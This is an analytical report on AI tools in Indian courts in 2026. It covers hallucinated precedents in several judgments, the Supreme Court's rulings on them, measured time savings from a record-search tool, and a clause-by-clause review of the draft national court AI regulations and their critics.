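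Finding a passage from a description of its contents took about 200 seconds with the PDF reader and six with the system. For requests such as "go to paragraph 23", the time fell from ten seconds to five. Khadloya and colleagues also give a longer time of 30 to 45 seconds, which includes a quick check that the passage is right. At that speed, a lawyer with 100 passages to find would still save more than four hours. The developers tested their own product, and independent researchers might find smaller savings.

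For searches, the system shows highlighted passages from the file instead of writing an answer. It assumes that users speak English. The researchers do not report separate results for scanned documents.

None of these studies measures how well OCR reads faded Indian site letters or pages in Tamil. *Beyond Top-K* gives a hint of the problem. Two of its questions depended on text damaged when software converted a PDF, and no system answered both correctly. To find out how accurately its own scans are read, a court would have to compare a random sample of pages with the machine-read text, which a clerk could do in a day or two.

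There is also little evidence on human checking, even though the Madras procedure relies on counsel to correct the draft order. None of these studies measures how often lawyers notice that an AI draft has left something out. Magesh and colleagues explain that even false statements are hard to catch when they come with a real citation, because the reader has to open the source, understand it and compare it with the claim. Longer answers take longer to check, and those from the Westlaw product averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI.

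In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Daniel Schwarcz, who led the trial with law students, also says that stronger writers sometimes do worse after they use AI to revise their work. This may be because they are tired, short of time or too willing to accept its suggestions. Counsel in the metro case had a strong motive to resist a bad draft, but a judge with many cases to hear and no stake in either version is more at risk of accepting one.

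### What a court trial should measure

To test the tool properly, the two legal teams in the metro dispute would have needed four measurements.

Before the court used the tool, its registry could have tested how many relevant passages the tool found. Each side would have given the registry a list of 25 passages that it knew to be important, including some on bad scans. Someone who had not seen the tool's results would then have written a question for each passage, and the registry would have counted how many passages the tool found. If it found 45 of the 50, it would score 90 percent, but with so few questions its true rate could easily be anywhere between about 79 and 96 percent. The registry could also have added some questions with no answer in the file and some that contained a mistake.

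**Statements supported by the cited page.** A lawyer would check each statement in the draft, or a random sample, against the original scan. The result needs careful reading, because a high score per statement can still leave several mistakes in a long document. Take an invented draft order of 20 pages with 20 factual statements on each, and suppose that 98.5 percent of the statements are supported, as in the best result on data protection law from Das and colleagues:

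- Expected number of unsupported statements: 400 × 0.015 = 6
- Chance that the whole draft has none: 0.985⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.002, or about 1 in 420

The second line assumes that mistakes occur independently. This is roughly right here, since the same formula predicts that about 24 percent of answers with 18 claims would contain a mistake, and Das and colleagues found 20.1 percent. Even if 99.9 percent of statements were supported, one draft in three would still contain a mistake.

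The test should also count omissions that matter to either side, because a draft with 400 correct statements would score 100 percent on the previous measure even if it left out the letter that decides the case. Each side should list what is missing before it sees the other side's list. A lawyer who works for neither side could then mark the omissions that might affect a ground for annulling the award. Human drafters leave things out too, so the court would also need a draft prepared without AI for at least one petition. Otherwise it could not tell whether ten serious omissions were unusually many or about as many as a good law clerk would make.

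A count of the hours saved has to include the time that the judge, the court staff and both legal teams spend working on the draft and checking it. Suppose the tool saves the judge 20 hours of reading, but each legal team spends 15 extra hours checking the result. The judge could hear other cases sooner, which may be worth it in a court with a long backlog. But the tool would have added 10 hours of work overall, and the parties would have to pay for their lawyers' extra time.

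## Invented precedents in Indian judgments during 2026

A week before Justice Venkatesh's order, the Andhra Pradesh High Court upheld a ruling in which the trial judge had cited four nonexistent cases from an AI tool. By July the Supreme Court had called relying on such cases misconduct and annulled another decision because of it, and the Delhi High Court had suspended a third over similar suspicions. All three disputes involve using AI to find law, which was not Superlaw Courts' task. The Supreme Court's response still matters to any Indian judge who drafts with AI help, as Justice Venkatesh planned to.

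Indian courts must follow the Supreme Court on points of law, so a judge usually supports a legal point by citing an earlier decision. The citation (2013) 14 SCC 95, for example, refers to page 95 of volume 14 for 2013 of *Supreme Court Cases*, a series of law reports. Language models are trained on thousands of citations in this form and can easily generate a new one, with plausible party names, for a case that does not exist.

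### A land dispute in Vijayawada

The first case began as a 2019 lawsuit over land in the city of Vijayawada. In December 2024 the High Court told the trial court to appoint an advocate commissioner, a lawyer who inspects a site and reports back. The commissioner was to find out, with a local surveyor's help, whether the land fell within a property that one of the defendants had bought in 1989. After the report came in July 2025, the defendants asked the trial judge to strike it out, alleging that the commissioner had colluded with the plaintiffs and had not used the surveyor.

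The judge refused on 19 August 2025 because the report was only one piece of evidence and the defendants could challenge it at trial. She cited four decisions in support. One was dated 1071, but no such case exists from that year or from 1971, which looks like the intended date.

The defendants' lawyer told the High Court that he could not find the four cases by citation or by the parties' names. The High Court asked the trial judge to explain. She reported that she had used an AI tool for the first time, had believed its references were genuine, and had since failed to find them in law journals or official databases.

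In *Civil Revision Petition No. 2487 of 2025*, Justice Ravi Nath Tilhari accepted the trial judge's explanation and upheld her order. Under his test, a decision that mentions invented cases can stand as long as the judge stated and applied the law correctly. He found two real Supreme Court decisions that treat a commissioner's report as evidence that a court weighs but need not follow, so the trial judge's conclusion was sound even though her order mentioned invented cases.

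The defendants went to the Supreme Court, where Justices P. S. Narasimha and Alok Aradhe took a much harsher view on 27 February 2026. In *Gummadi Usha Rani & Anr. versus Sure Mallikarjuna Rao & Anr* (2026), they declared that a decision based on fake judgments is "not an error in the decision making" but misconduct, and that legal consequences would follow. They barred the trial court from acting on the commissioner's report while the case was pending. They also asked for responses from the government's two most senior lawyers and the Bar Council of India, which regulates the profession, and appointed the senior advocate Shyam Divan to assist them. The order does not discuss the trial judge's explanation, though an honest mistake on first use seems far from what most people would call misconduct.

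*Use Of AI-Generated Fake Judgments* (Shrivastava, 2026) reports that at a hearing on 5 May, the two judges asked the Bar Council to set up an expert committee but made no formal order. They asked who is responsible when a judge's own research produces a false case. They also suggested that hallucinations were inevitable because India has no "sovereign" language models and the available algorithms may be open-source. That explanation is doubtful, because models make things up whoever owns them. A model built in India would do so too unless something checked its citations against a real database.

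Shrivastava writes that a litigant had cited the four cases, but the trial judge's account shows that she found them herself. This matters because when a lawyer cites a false case, the other side can look it up before the judge rules. When a judge finds one after the hearing, the parties first see it in the decision, and their only remedy then is to challenge the order.

### Airline tickets in Delhi

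In the second case, a tour operator sued Akasa Air, alleging that the airline had abruptly cancelled its entire booking of 640 seats. On 24 February 2026, a district judge in Delhi ordered the airline to pay Rs 1.088 crore (10.88 million rupees) for lost profits.

The airline appealed and alleged that the judge had used AI to draft the judgment. The cited cases were real, but the airline said the judgment attributed legal propositions to them that they do not contain. The airline gave the High Court a table of the Supreme Court decisions and the propositions it said were invented. It also alleged that AI had written the passages explaining why the precedents the airline relied on did not apply.

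Two Delhi High Court judges read the district judge's judgment and the table. In *SNV Aviation Pvt Ltd versus ABS Tour and Travels*, dated 30 April 2026, they wrote that the drafting gave a first impression that the district judge may have used AI, but they would not go further without examining the matter. They also wanted to know whether anyone had properly reviewed the text if the judge had used AI.

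Their caution was sensible, because writing style is poor evidence of AI use. In January 2026 the Bombay High Court inferred from green tick boxes, bullet points and repetition that a litigant's submissions came from a tool such as ChatGPT. The submissions also relied on a case without providing a citation or a copy. The Supreme Court took up the dispute on 26 March, according to Law and Other Things' *Phantom Precedents*. It deleted the Bombay court's critical remarks as an indulgence to a man who denied citing the case, without deciding whether his denial was true. LiveLaw's *Menace Of Citing AI-Generated Fake Judgments Rampant Not Just In India* reports that the judges nevertheless called fake citations a menace in all courts.

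A table that compares a judgment with its sources is better evidence of AI use than the judgment's style. It can prove that a statement about a precedent is false, but a tired judge may have misread the case without using software.

The airline also had a strong argument unrelated to AI. The award equalled the full price of the tickets, 640 seats at Rs 17,000 each. A tour operator has to pay for the seats it resells, so its profit would have been much smaller, and the High Court said the full amount obviously could not count as lost profit. It suspended the judgment on condition that the airline deposit Rs 20 lakh (two million rupees) by 30 May. It also sent for the trial court's record and set the next hearing for 20 August. The order therefore does not establish that a Delhi judge used AI, and the High Court might well have suspended the judgment because of the lost-profit calculation alone.

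### A company tribunal in Mumbai

The third case produced the clearest ruling. Jammu and Kashmir Bank had lent money to Pan India Utilities Distribution Company, an electricity distributor, and Essel Infraprojects had guaranteed the loans. When the borrower stopped paying, the bank asked the National Company Law Tribunal in Mumbai to start insolvency proceedings against Essel. The tribunal agreed on 28 August 2024. It appointed a professional to run the process and imposed a moratorium.

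Pooja Ramesh Singh, a director whose powers the proceedings had suspended, appealed. She argued that a corporate reorganisation had moved Essel's liabilities to another company, and that the bank had given up the guarantee because a renewed loan letter of 2017 did not mention it. The appeal tribunal rejected both arguments on 11 September 2025. It relied on clause 8, under which the guarantee stayed in force if Essel merged with another company. It also repeated six Supreme Court citations from the first tribunal's order, apparently without looking any of them up.

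According to Bar and Bench's *NCLT relied on "hallucinated citations" in its judgment*, Singh's counsel, Madhavi Divan, told the Supreme Court that the citations were false, and the judges thought the issue went to the core of the proceedings' integrity. Nobody disputed that the citations were false. Justices Narasimha and Aradhe, the same two judges as in the Andhra Pradesh case, also checked each citation themselves and published the results in the Supreme Court of India's *Pooja Ramesh Singh versus Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd. & Anr* (2026), dated 2 July.

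| Case as the tribunal cited it | What the Supreme Court found |
|---|---|
| State Bank of India v. Shree Ram Urban Infrastructure, 2020 | The citation belongs to a case with different parties, and the paragraph does not exist |
| Everest Kento Cylinders v. Union of India, 2015 | Correct citation, but the paragraph does not exist |
| ICICI Bank v. Urban Infrastructure Real Estate, 2019 | The citation does not exist |
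| V.S. Dempo v. Reliance Communications, 2021 | The citation does not exist |
| Canara Bank v. N.G. Subbaraya Setty, 2018 | Correct citation, but the paragraph does not exist |
| Sarbjit Singh v. Union Bank of India, 2022 | The citation does not exist |

The bank swore in an affidavit that its lawyers had not cited these cases and that the tribunal had found them through its own research. The judgment does not identify who at the tribunal used AI or which tool they used.

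The judges compared invented precedents to a release of methyl isocyanate, the gas that killed thousands of people in Bhopal in 1984. They left general regulation to the national rules then in preparation, but laid down the following:

- Courts must have zero tolerance for anyone who produces, cites or uses AI-generated precedents without verifying them. An advocate who does so commits misconduct, and a judge who relies on such material commits "a serious lapse".
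- A decision that relies on an invented precedent is no decision in law. A higher court must set it aside "even if an iota" of such material entered the decision-making, whether or not it affected the result.
- The Bar Council of India must form a committee, write a guiding principle to prevent such filings and prescribe the disciplinary action for breaking it. This turned the informal request of 5 May into a direction, though with no deadline.
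- The Mumbai tribunal must hear the bank's application again, preferably within two weeks, and decide it on its merits, on which the Supreme Court expressed no view. Until then the parties must leave things as they stood on 2 July.

The judges added that their ruling does not affect the legitimate use of AI. They wanted courts to adopt the technology, with a human in control at every stage.

The Bar Council has since taken a similar position on lawyers. According to Choudhury's *Can lawyers face action for AI-generated fake citations?*, it told parliament that advocates must verify all AI research and cannot blame the technology for fabricated cases. But the judges had written that declarations are not enough without accountability, and they ordered a disciplinary process only for lawyers, even though the evidence in both of their cases pointed to judges. They had also softened their language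 about judges, from "misconduct" in February to "serious lapse" in July.

The Supreme Court's July judgment does not mention Justice Tilhari's test, but it is incompatible with it. He asked whether a decision got the law right, whereas the Supreme Court now asks only whether the decision contains invented material. The order against Essel might have survived under his test, because the appeal tribunal's reading of clause 8 did not depend on the six citations.

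The stricter rule is hard on a party that did nothing wrong. The bank had not cited the false cases, but it had to start again 22 months after the tribunal admitted its application. Justice Tilhari's approach, however, requires a higher court to work out whether a judge would have decided the same way without the invented cases, and it gives judges less reason to check citations. A losing party is also entitled to the judge's actual reasons, which an invented decision cannot supply.

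### More checking for court staff

Before the July ruling, Chief Justice Surya Kant had said from the bench that AI was paradoxically adding work, because court staff now had to verify that cited cases existed before proceedings could continue (Pandit and Zaffar, 2026, *Inside India's courts, AI's growing role sparks concern*). Pandit and Zaffar paraphrase the remark and give no figures, so it is only an impression, but his court had been finding non-existent cases in its own filings. In February a bench that he led had complained about petitions drafted with AI, after Justice B. V. Nagarathna came across one such case, called "Mercy vs Mankind", ThePrint reported.

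Looking up the six Mumbai citations would have exposed four of them, because three lead to no case and one leads to a case with different parties. The other two cite real judgments, so catching them required opening each judgment and looking for the cited paragraph, which takes much longer. Prokerala's *AI best suited for routine court work, not deciding cases* (2026) reports that former Chief Justice D. Y. Chandrachud also drew attention to both kinds of invention in November 2026, and said that the best use of AI in a court is "the boring one".

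In April Chief Justice Kant told judicial officers to approach AI with "discernment, not deference", as Rediff's *CJI Urges Caution On AI In Judiciary, Emphasises Human Element* (2026) reports. Hindustan Times' *Ban on AI neither practicable nor wise, says CJI Surya Kant* (2026) reports that by November he was arguing that a ban would only lead people to use AI in secret, where institutions could not examine it. The Vijayawada case supports his argument, since nobody knew the trial judge had used AI until the High Court asked her, whereas in Madras both sides knew about the AI tool from the first day.

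### Finding law and searching a file

These cases are weak evidence against the Madras trial. The trial judge in Vijayawada asked an AI tool for case law, and it supplied cases from outside the papers before her. In Madras, Superlaw Courts was limited to the filed papers, and users were not supposed to ask it for precedents. British regulators relied on a similar restriction when they authorised Garfield Law, an AI-driven law firm, in 2025. They first checked that its system could not propose case law, which they considered a high-risk area for language models. The Supreme Court of India cites that approval in its July judgment.

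But case files contain a lot of law, because written submissions cite precedents and lawyers often give the judge a compilation of the judgments they rely on. In October 2026 the Supreme Court criticised a lawyer over a compilation that allegedly contained AI-generated judgments (LiveLaw, *Supreme Court Flags AI-Generated Fake Judgments In Compilation Filed By Party*, 2026). The lawyer tried to blame the clients and claimed not to know what it contained (Thyagarajan, *Supreme Court laments lawyer blaming client for AI-generated fake judgments*).

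If someone had loaded that compilation into a record-bound tool and asked what authority supports the appellants, the tool, working as designed, could have quoted the invented judgment word for word and linked to the right page. A judge who followed the link would have found the passage there, but the link would not have shown that the case did not exist.

In the metro dispute, the older papers are probably free of AI-invented precedents because they predate ChatGPT. Any submissions counsel filed for the February 2026 hearing could contain them. The draft order could repeat a false citation from those submissions and still pass counsel's check, because it would have reported the submissions accurately. The opposing lawyers would have good reason to look up the cited case, as the defendants' lawyer did in Vijayawada, but the procedure did not require them to.

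The judge's own legal research had even less protection. Justice Venkatesh planned to circulate the facts and arguments but not his reasoning, so the parties would not see a false case from his research until the judgment. He had said he would decide without AI, which should prevent this if it also applies to anyone who does research for him.

Mistakes about the record are also harder for outsiders to find than mistakes about the law. Anyone with access to the law reports can discover that a precedent is false, even years later. If a draft order gave the wrong date for a letter about a station site, only people with the case file could tell. The three disputes are weak evidence of how often AI misstates facts in Indian judgments, because the losing parties in all of them found problems they could check against published sources.

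It is debatable whether the July rule covers such a factual mistake. Its broadest sentence condemns any "fake or hallucinated material" in the decision-making, and a party that lost in the metro case could quote it against a judgment containing an invented letter. But the judges then explained that they were concerned with material presented as a court precedent. On that reading, an invented letter would be an ordinary error of fact, and the losing party would have to show that it mattered.

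A false precedent in the draft's summary of arguments is more awkward, because the ruling forbids judges to "cite, refer to, or rely on" such material. Read literally, that covers a judgment that only records what counsel cited. A sensible appeal court would probably distinguish reporting an argument from accepting it, but Justice Venkatesh could avoid the question by having someone look up every cited case in the law reports and read the passage before he signs.

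## The Supreme Court's draft rules of June 2026 and the Madras trial

When the Supreme Court annulled the Mumbai decision in July 2026, it left the wider regulation of AI to national rules that were still being drafted. One of the two judges, Justice Narasimha, chairs the AI committee that drafted these rules, the Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026* (2026), and published the draft for comment on 3 June. Mehta and Nayak (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence In Indian Judiciary*, call the draft India's first attempt at a comprehensive, binding national framework for AI in courts.

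The draft rules appeared four months after the Madras order, so Justice Venkatesh could not have broken them. If the Madras High Court adopted them unchanged, judges could still use AI to search and summarise a case file, but could not choose the tool on their own. Using the tool to help write the facts would probably need specific approval, and the public log might break one of the draft's absolute bans.

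### Who drafted the rules and where they would apply

Chief Justice Surya Kant reconstituted the committee in December 2025, with four members, to oversee the judiciary's adoption of AI tools, according to News On AIR's *Supreme Court reconstitutes AI Committee* (2025). The members included High Court judges from Madhya Pradesh and Kerala, according to Lokmat Times' *CJI Kant reconstitutes SC's Artificial Intelligence Committee* (2025). But LiveLaw lists only three members of the committee that released the draft, all Supreme Court judges: Narasimha, Joymalya Bagchi and K. V. Viswanathan. Either the membership had changed or LiveLaw left out the High Court judges. Their involvement would have helped the committee answer critics who thought the Supreme Court was imposing rules on other courts.

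The committee first gave the public until 20 June to comment. After requests for more time, the Supreme Court of India extended the deadline to 15 July.

Regulation 2 covers the Supreme Court, the High Courts, the lower courts, and the tribunals and commissions that decide disputes. The draft does not define a tribunal, but its wording implies a standing public body with a chairperson or president, so private arbitrators probably fall outside it. If so, arbitrators could use an AI tool that the draft would bar the court reviewing their award from using.

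Under regulation 1(2), the Chief Justice of India would decide when the rules take effect in the Supreme Court, and each High Court's Chief Justice would decide for that court and those below it. Different provisions could start on different dates, and there is no deadline. Madras could therefore adopt the rules years after Kerala, or adopt the bans well before the approval procedure.

### Permitted and prohibited uses

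Regulation 19(1) lists 11 purposes for which courts may use AI. They include checking new filings, transcribing hearings, translating judgments and answering litigants' questions about procedure. Item (d) covers legal research, finding precedents, verifying citations and summarising documents. Every listed use needs prior written approval, and officers nominated by the court must supervise and verify it. Under regulation 19(2), any other use needs its own written approval, with reasons.

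Regulation 20(1) contains nine bans that no authority may relax. Five of them bear on a tool like the one in Madras:

- (b) No judgment, order, or finding of fact or law may rest solely on AI output.
- (c) AI may not adjudicate without human review, and its output on such questions is only advisory.
- (d) Courts may not use AI to score people, for example on their suitability for bail or their credibility as witnesses.
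- (e) Courts may not use an undisclosed, opaque or unexplainable system where it may materially affect someone's rights.
- (i) Courts may not use AI in a way that may compromise the confidentiality of judicial deliberations.

The draft's wording is looser than the ban on using AI to reach decisions that news reports described. The word "solely" in (b) and the condition about human review in (c) would let a judge with the necessary approval ask AI how to decide an issue, as long as the judge then evaluated the answer independently. Regulation 3 adds to the confusion by defining algorithmic decision-making as any use of an algorithm's output to inform a decision, even in part. A judge who reads an AI summary before ruling is therefore engaged in it, but the ban applies only if the judge relies on it "alone".

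*Commitments Without Architecture* (2026), a law journal article, reads these bans more broadly, as reserving adjudication for the judge. In their defence, it argues that a bail decision based partly on a score the accused cannot see or challenge is not a reasoned decision. The draft forbids such scores outright, but not other AI advice about the merits. Justice Venkatesh set a stricter limit for himself in January, when he ordered that reliance on AI would end before he decided the case.

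### Approval, suppliers and case files

An AI Committee in each High Court would approve tools. Under regulation 33, it would have at least three judges, including a chair with at least five years on the bench. A secretariat of legal and technical staff would support them. Before approving a tool, the committee would have to obtain an impact assessment under regulation 35, covering how the tool works, its training data, its security, and the risks of bias and hallucination. Regulation 36 would also allow, but not require, the committee to order a test of the tool's accuracy and other qualities in a controlled environment.

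Private suppliers face further conditions under regulation 46. The committee must examine their technical ability, security and finances. The contract must forbid them from using court data for any other purpose, or from retraining a model on it without written approval, and must let the secretariat inspect the system. It must also protect the court from liability for harm caused by defects. A start-up might find the liability condition the hardest to meet, because a mistake in one construction case could cost more than the company is worth.

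Regulation 46 addresses the limited transparency in how courts choose suppliers and validate their AI tools. A study of AI in Indian courts had found this problem, according to the United Nations Development Programme article *Ahead of India AI Impact Summit, experts discuss safeguards for AI*.

The draft separately protects case files as "sensitive judicial data". The term includes any information that identifies a party, witness or lawyer, so most pages of a court file probably contain some. Under regulation 48, nobody may transfer such data to a system outside the court's direct control without the committee's express written authorisation. The contract must also set requirements for processing the data on the premises or in a "sovereign cloud", a term the draft does not define.

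### Checking, disclosure and responsibility for errors

Regulation 8(3) requires reasonable care to verify AI output before a court uses it, but the responsible officer may skip the check if they record their reasons in writing. The draft gives no examples of a good reason. An officer could cite a heavy workload, even though mistakes are more likely to be missed when people are busy.

Under regulation 43, a court must inform the parties when AI materially assists with case management or document analysis in a way that may affect their case. Lawyers who use AI to prepare a document must file a certificate with it, and the court must declare its own use on a separate form. A study group at Jawaharlal Nehru University in Delhi pointed out that the committee did not publish either form with the draft (Mishra, Narain and colleagues, *Comments and Suggestions on the Draft Regulations for Use of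 Artificial Intelligence*). It is therefore unclear whether a judge would have to declare only the tool's name or also the questions put to it.

Each court would keep a register of approved tools, with their purposes, suppliers, audits and known failures (regulation 37). It would audit every tool at least once a year (38), keep a database of incidents (39) and publish an annual report (45). None of these records would show what a judge asked a tool in a particular case, which the Madras log was to record.

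Regulation 8(1) makes the officer who takes a decision solely accountable for it, even if an AI tool's hallucination caused the error. Regulation 43(6) applies the same principle to anyone who files false AI-generated material. Indian lawyers often use "judicial officer" to mean a judge of the lower courts, so the final rules should state that the term includes High Court judges. Regulation 4 already implies this, because it reserves all questions of law and fact for "judicial officers".

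### How the Madras trial compares

| Part of the Madras trial | Position under the draft | Regulations |
|---|---|---|
| A private company's tool | Allowed with committee approval, an impact assessment and a detailed contract | 35, 46 |
| One judge's approval, with both sides' consent | Not enough without the committee's approval | 18, 19, 33 |
| Loading the case file into the tool | Needs written authorisation if the system is outside the court's control | 46(4)(j), 48 |
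| Searching and summarising the record | Allowed with approval and checking | 19(1)(d) |
| Helping to draft the facts | Probably needs specific approval; forbidden if a finding rests on it alone | 19(2), 20(1)(b) |
| Counsel's check of the draft order | Allowed, but the court must also check | 8(3), 19(1) |
| Trying the tool on a pending case | Allowed as an approved use, but not as a controlled environment test | 19, 36(3) |
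| Open interaction log | Not required, and possibly forbidden in part | 20(1)(i), 48 |

The parties' consent would have made little difference under the draft, which requires courts to tell parties about AI but not to ask for their agreement, and does not let agreement replace the committee's approval. A committee would have eased any pressure on counsel in Madras to agree. It would also have addressed the DAKSH report's finding, in February 2026, that courts adopted AI ad hoc and relied on individual champions instead of institutional policy. Chambers and Partners' *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts* cites that finding in its discussion of the draft.

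Approval would take time, though. The January order came only 15 days before the date set for the final hearing, and a committee could meet as rarely as once every three months. The secretariat can approve tools within 30 days, but only administrative ones that use none of the parties' personal data. A judge who needed another tool sooner would have to ask the Chief Justice to relax the rules for it under regulation 56.

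The help with drafting is harder to classify. Regulation 3 includes drafting among the court processes that the rules cover, but the only drafting on the list of permitted uses is of standard forms, notices and similar administrative documents. Item (d) allows summaries, but it seems a weak basis for drafting a statement of facts, though a court could argue that such a statement is a long summary. An ordinary summary helps a judge read the file, whereas the draft order was to become part of the court's decision. A careful judge would ask for specific approval.

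Even with approval, findings could not be based solely on AI output. Suppose the draft order stated that CMRL handed over a station site four months late, and the judge adopted the sentence without opening a document. If counsel had corrected the draft, the finding would rest partly on human work, but if they had read it quickly and changed nothing, it is unclear whether their check would count.

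Regulation 19 assigns the checking to officers the court nominates, and counsel could hardly fill that role while representing clients. A court could still keep counsel's check as an additional safeguard.

Draft regulation 36(3) would bar anyone from using the output of a controlled environment test in a real decision. In Madras, counsel were to test the tool for a week, and then the court was to use it for the order in the same case. If the whole exercise counted as a test, the court could not have used the draft order. Oddly, though, the committee could approve the same tool for live use without ordering a test.

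Mishra and colleagues see a contradiction in regulation 36, because a trial in real conditions is meant to show whether a tool causes errors or disruption, so it cannot be free of risk. The court could resolve this by running the tool alongside the ordinary preparation of a real case and keeping its draft from the judge until after judgment. The court would then also have a human account of the facts to compare with the draft.

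The log is the most open part of the Madras arrangement, but also the part most likely to conflict with an absolute ban. Regulation 20(1)(i) protects the confidentiality of judicial deliberations, and not even the Chief Justice could make an exception. A judge's questions can reveal doubts about an argument. The judge could reply that asking a tool to find a letter is reading rather than deliberating, and that he chose to publish the questions himself. The draft does not state whether a judge can waive confidentiality. Publishing the answers could also expose sensitive judicial data, which regulation 48 protects.

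Mishra and colleagues suggest a more limited disclosure. The court would tell litigants that the judge consulted AI, what kind of output it gave and whether the judge followed it. That would protect the judge's thinking better than an open log, but readers could not see whether the judge's questions to the AI were fair to both sides.

### The critics and the replies to them

Critics first questioned whether the Supreme Court could make these rules for other courts. LiveLaw's *Whether Draft AI Rules Apply To High Courts* (2026) argues that the High Courts must follow the Supreme Court's judgments but are not under its administration, and that creating a permanent, funded bureaucracy is a job for the legislature. In July, the Supreme Court Advocates-on-Record Association (SCAORA) also questioned the Court's authority, pointing out that Article 145 of the Constitution lets the Supreme Court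 regulate its own procedure, not that of the High Courts.

The best reply is that the rules would not bind a High Court until its own Chief Justice brought them into force, so each court would in effect be adopting them. This argument works for the bans and the disclosure duties, but less well for regulation 24, which would let a central body later revise the minimum standards for every court. Mishra and colleagues suggest binding rules for the Supreme Court and a model version for the other courts, like the one the Supreme Court's e-Committee produced for live-streaming hearings.

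LiveLaw reports that SCAORA also found a contradiction in Regulation 7, which requires courts to use explainable tools but allows opaque ones under heightened scrutiny. The association wants to ban "black box" systems, whose internal reasoning nobody can trace, from high-risk work. The draft does not define high-risk work. If it included summarising evidence for a judge, the ban would rule out practically every tool built on a large language model, presumably including Superlaw Courts.

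A supporter of the draft could answer that a judge can check a sentence against the page it cites without knowing how the model produced it. This check works well for false statements but poorly for omissions. Mehta and Nayak instead propose minimum technical standards, which would require a tool to give evidence for its output in terms its users understand, and explanations that reflect the actual process. A tool limited to the record could provide evidence by linking to the right pages, but its developer would find it much harder to prove that an explanation was faithful.

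Regulation 38(2) requires in-house audits and forbids courts from sharing source code or data with outsiders for off-site audits. Mehta and Nayak, like the university group, want independent audits under strict confidentiality terms. The university group adds that most AI systems depend on cloud services outside the court building. Chambers and Partners doubts that courts have the technical staff to audit complex models regularly.

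The argument for in-house audits is that every outside auditor is another person with access to confidential material. The draft's wording also seems to allow a court to bring independent experts into its own building. Those experts could measure how many known passages a tool finds in a file without seeing the source code, so the draft would not prevent the most useful test for a tool like the one in Madras.

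SCAORA also warned about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily, among overworked judges and staff. Mishra and colleagues share this concern and object that the draft requires no human oversight of document summaries. That objection is mistaken, because the opening words of regulation 19(1) require supervision and verification for every listed use. The mistake is understandable, since only some items on the list repeat the requirement.

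The main concern behind the draft rules remains, because an officer could approve a summary without opening the file. A court could test how carefully its officers check summaries by putting a few deliberate mistakes in samples and counting how many the officers catch.

Regulation 52 lets people harmed by AI apply to the court that used it, but only if the use was prohibited. Mehta and Nayak object that there are no deadlines, standards of evidence or rules on compensation. The restriction to prohibited uses seems a bigger problem. If an approved tool left a vital letter out of a summary and a party lost the case as a result, the party could not use regulation 52. Regulation 53 preserves other legal remedies, so the party could still appeal. That may be enough for a company whose lawyers know about the letter, but a person without a lawyer may never discover the omission.

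Mehta and Nayak also write that there are no binding training standards. This is partly unfair, because Regulation 49 makes training compulsory for judges, lawyers and staff who have to use AI, and lists five subjects, including how to recognise hallucinations. But it sets no minimum hours and no penalty for missing the training. Even a short course might have helped the trial judge in Vijayawada, who was using AI for the first time.

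SCAORA wants the certificate requirement for lawyers removed because advocates are already responsible for the accuracy of everything they file, according to Bar and Bench's *SCAORA seeks removal of mandatory AI disclosure requirement for lawyers*. The certificate could still help the other side and the court's staff decide which papers to check first. It would be less useful if almost every filing carried one, which seems likely because the draft covers general-purpose software with AI built in, and Mishra and colleagues note that nearly all digital tools now include some AI.

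Data protection drew criticism too. *Comments on the draft 'Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence'* (2026), by the Indian digital rights group SFLC.in, calls the safeguards for sensitive judicial data inadequate, and SCAORA is concerned about foreign companies controlling the infrastructure. The contract terms in regulation 46 address some of these concerns. But a committee can authorise a transfer to an outside system, and the draft sets no criteria for that decision.

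Better drafting will not settle the disagreement about caution as easily. Regulations 16 and 17 create a presumption in favour of responsible adoption, and a court that restricts a tool must give written reasons. SCAORA prefers a phased introduction, with no AI in functions that directly affect litigants until there are adequate safeguards. Mishra and colleagues object that the presumption puts the burden of proof on the wrong side and that the draft does not show how AI would reduce the backlog.

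*Analyzing Liability In 2026 Draft Regulations For Using Artificial Intelligence In Courts* (Meshram and Kumar, 2026) calls the adoption of AI imperative because of that backlog. Delay causes real harm, but this supports a presumption only for tools that still save time when the time people spend checking their output is counted. The committee could require evidence of that saving before a tool goes into general use, and courts could still collect it through small trials.

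### The position in December 2026

In July Justice Narasimha assured SCAORA that the draft and its recommendations would be discussed extensively in the following weeks. As of early December, searches had found no report of a final version. In late November the Hindi newspaper Jagran still called the rules a draft. Bar and Bench reported that on 28 November Justice Pratibha Singh of the Delhi High Court described the Supreme Court's "2026 regulations" as a foundation for adopting AI. She was probably referring to the draft, so her remark is not good evidence that the rules are final.

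High Courts can make their own policies in the meantime, and at least two have done so. Mehta and Nayak contrast Kerala's policy with a more cautious one from the Gujarat High Court. According to a headline they cite from The Hindu, Gujarat bars AI from decision-making and judgment drafting. That policy might well have ruled out the Madras draft order, even with both sides' consent. It is unclear whether the Madras High Court has adopted its own policy. Mehta and Nayak do not mention one, but they were only giving examples.

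Justice Singh's main request in November was for dedicated AI platforms that would keep confidential files off public services, but these would not solve every problem she described. She recalled a lawyer, apparently in the Louboutin case, who had used a ChatGPT answer to show that a luxury brand was the best known for spiked shoes. When her office changed the prompt, the chatbot named other companies. A court's own platform could be just as sensitive to wording, so there is good reason to record the prompts as well as the answers. She also described a tax order that the court had to set aside because three of the four or five decisions it cited were fictitious.

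A week earlier, Chief Justice Alpesh Kogje of the Madhya Pradesh High Court had described AI mainly as a way to improve access to justice. He told a conference in Jabalpur that delay can keep a prisoner awaiting trial in custody for years, or lead a small business to give up a valid claim because enforcing it costs too much. According to Pratap and Nath, he proposed tools to help people find the right court, legal aid and the documents they need. He also wanted a digital system linking prisons, police stations, courts and legal aid offices, so that vulnerable accused people would get a lawyer and officials could check that the lawyer was representing them effectively.

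The draft already permits chatbots to guide litigants under human oversight. Kogje also suggested using AI to register cases, check new filings and group cases that raise the same legal issue. Few of these tasks require AI to summarise disputed evidence, and many of the people he hoped to help cannot afford a lawyer to check a summary. A tool like the one in Madras could help them only indirectly, by freeing judges' time for other cases.
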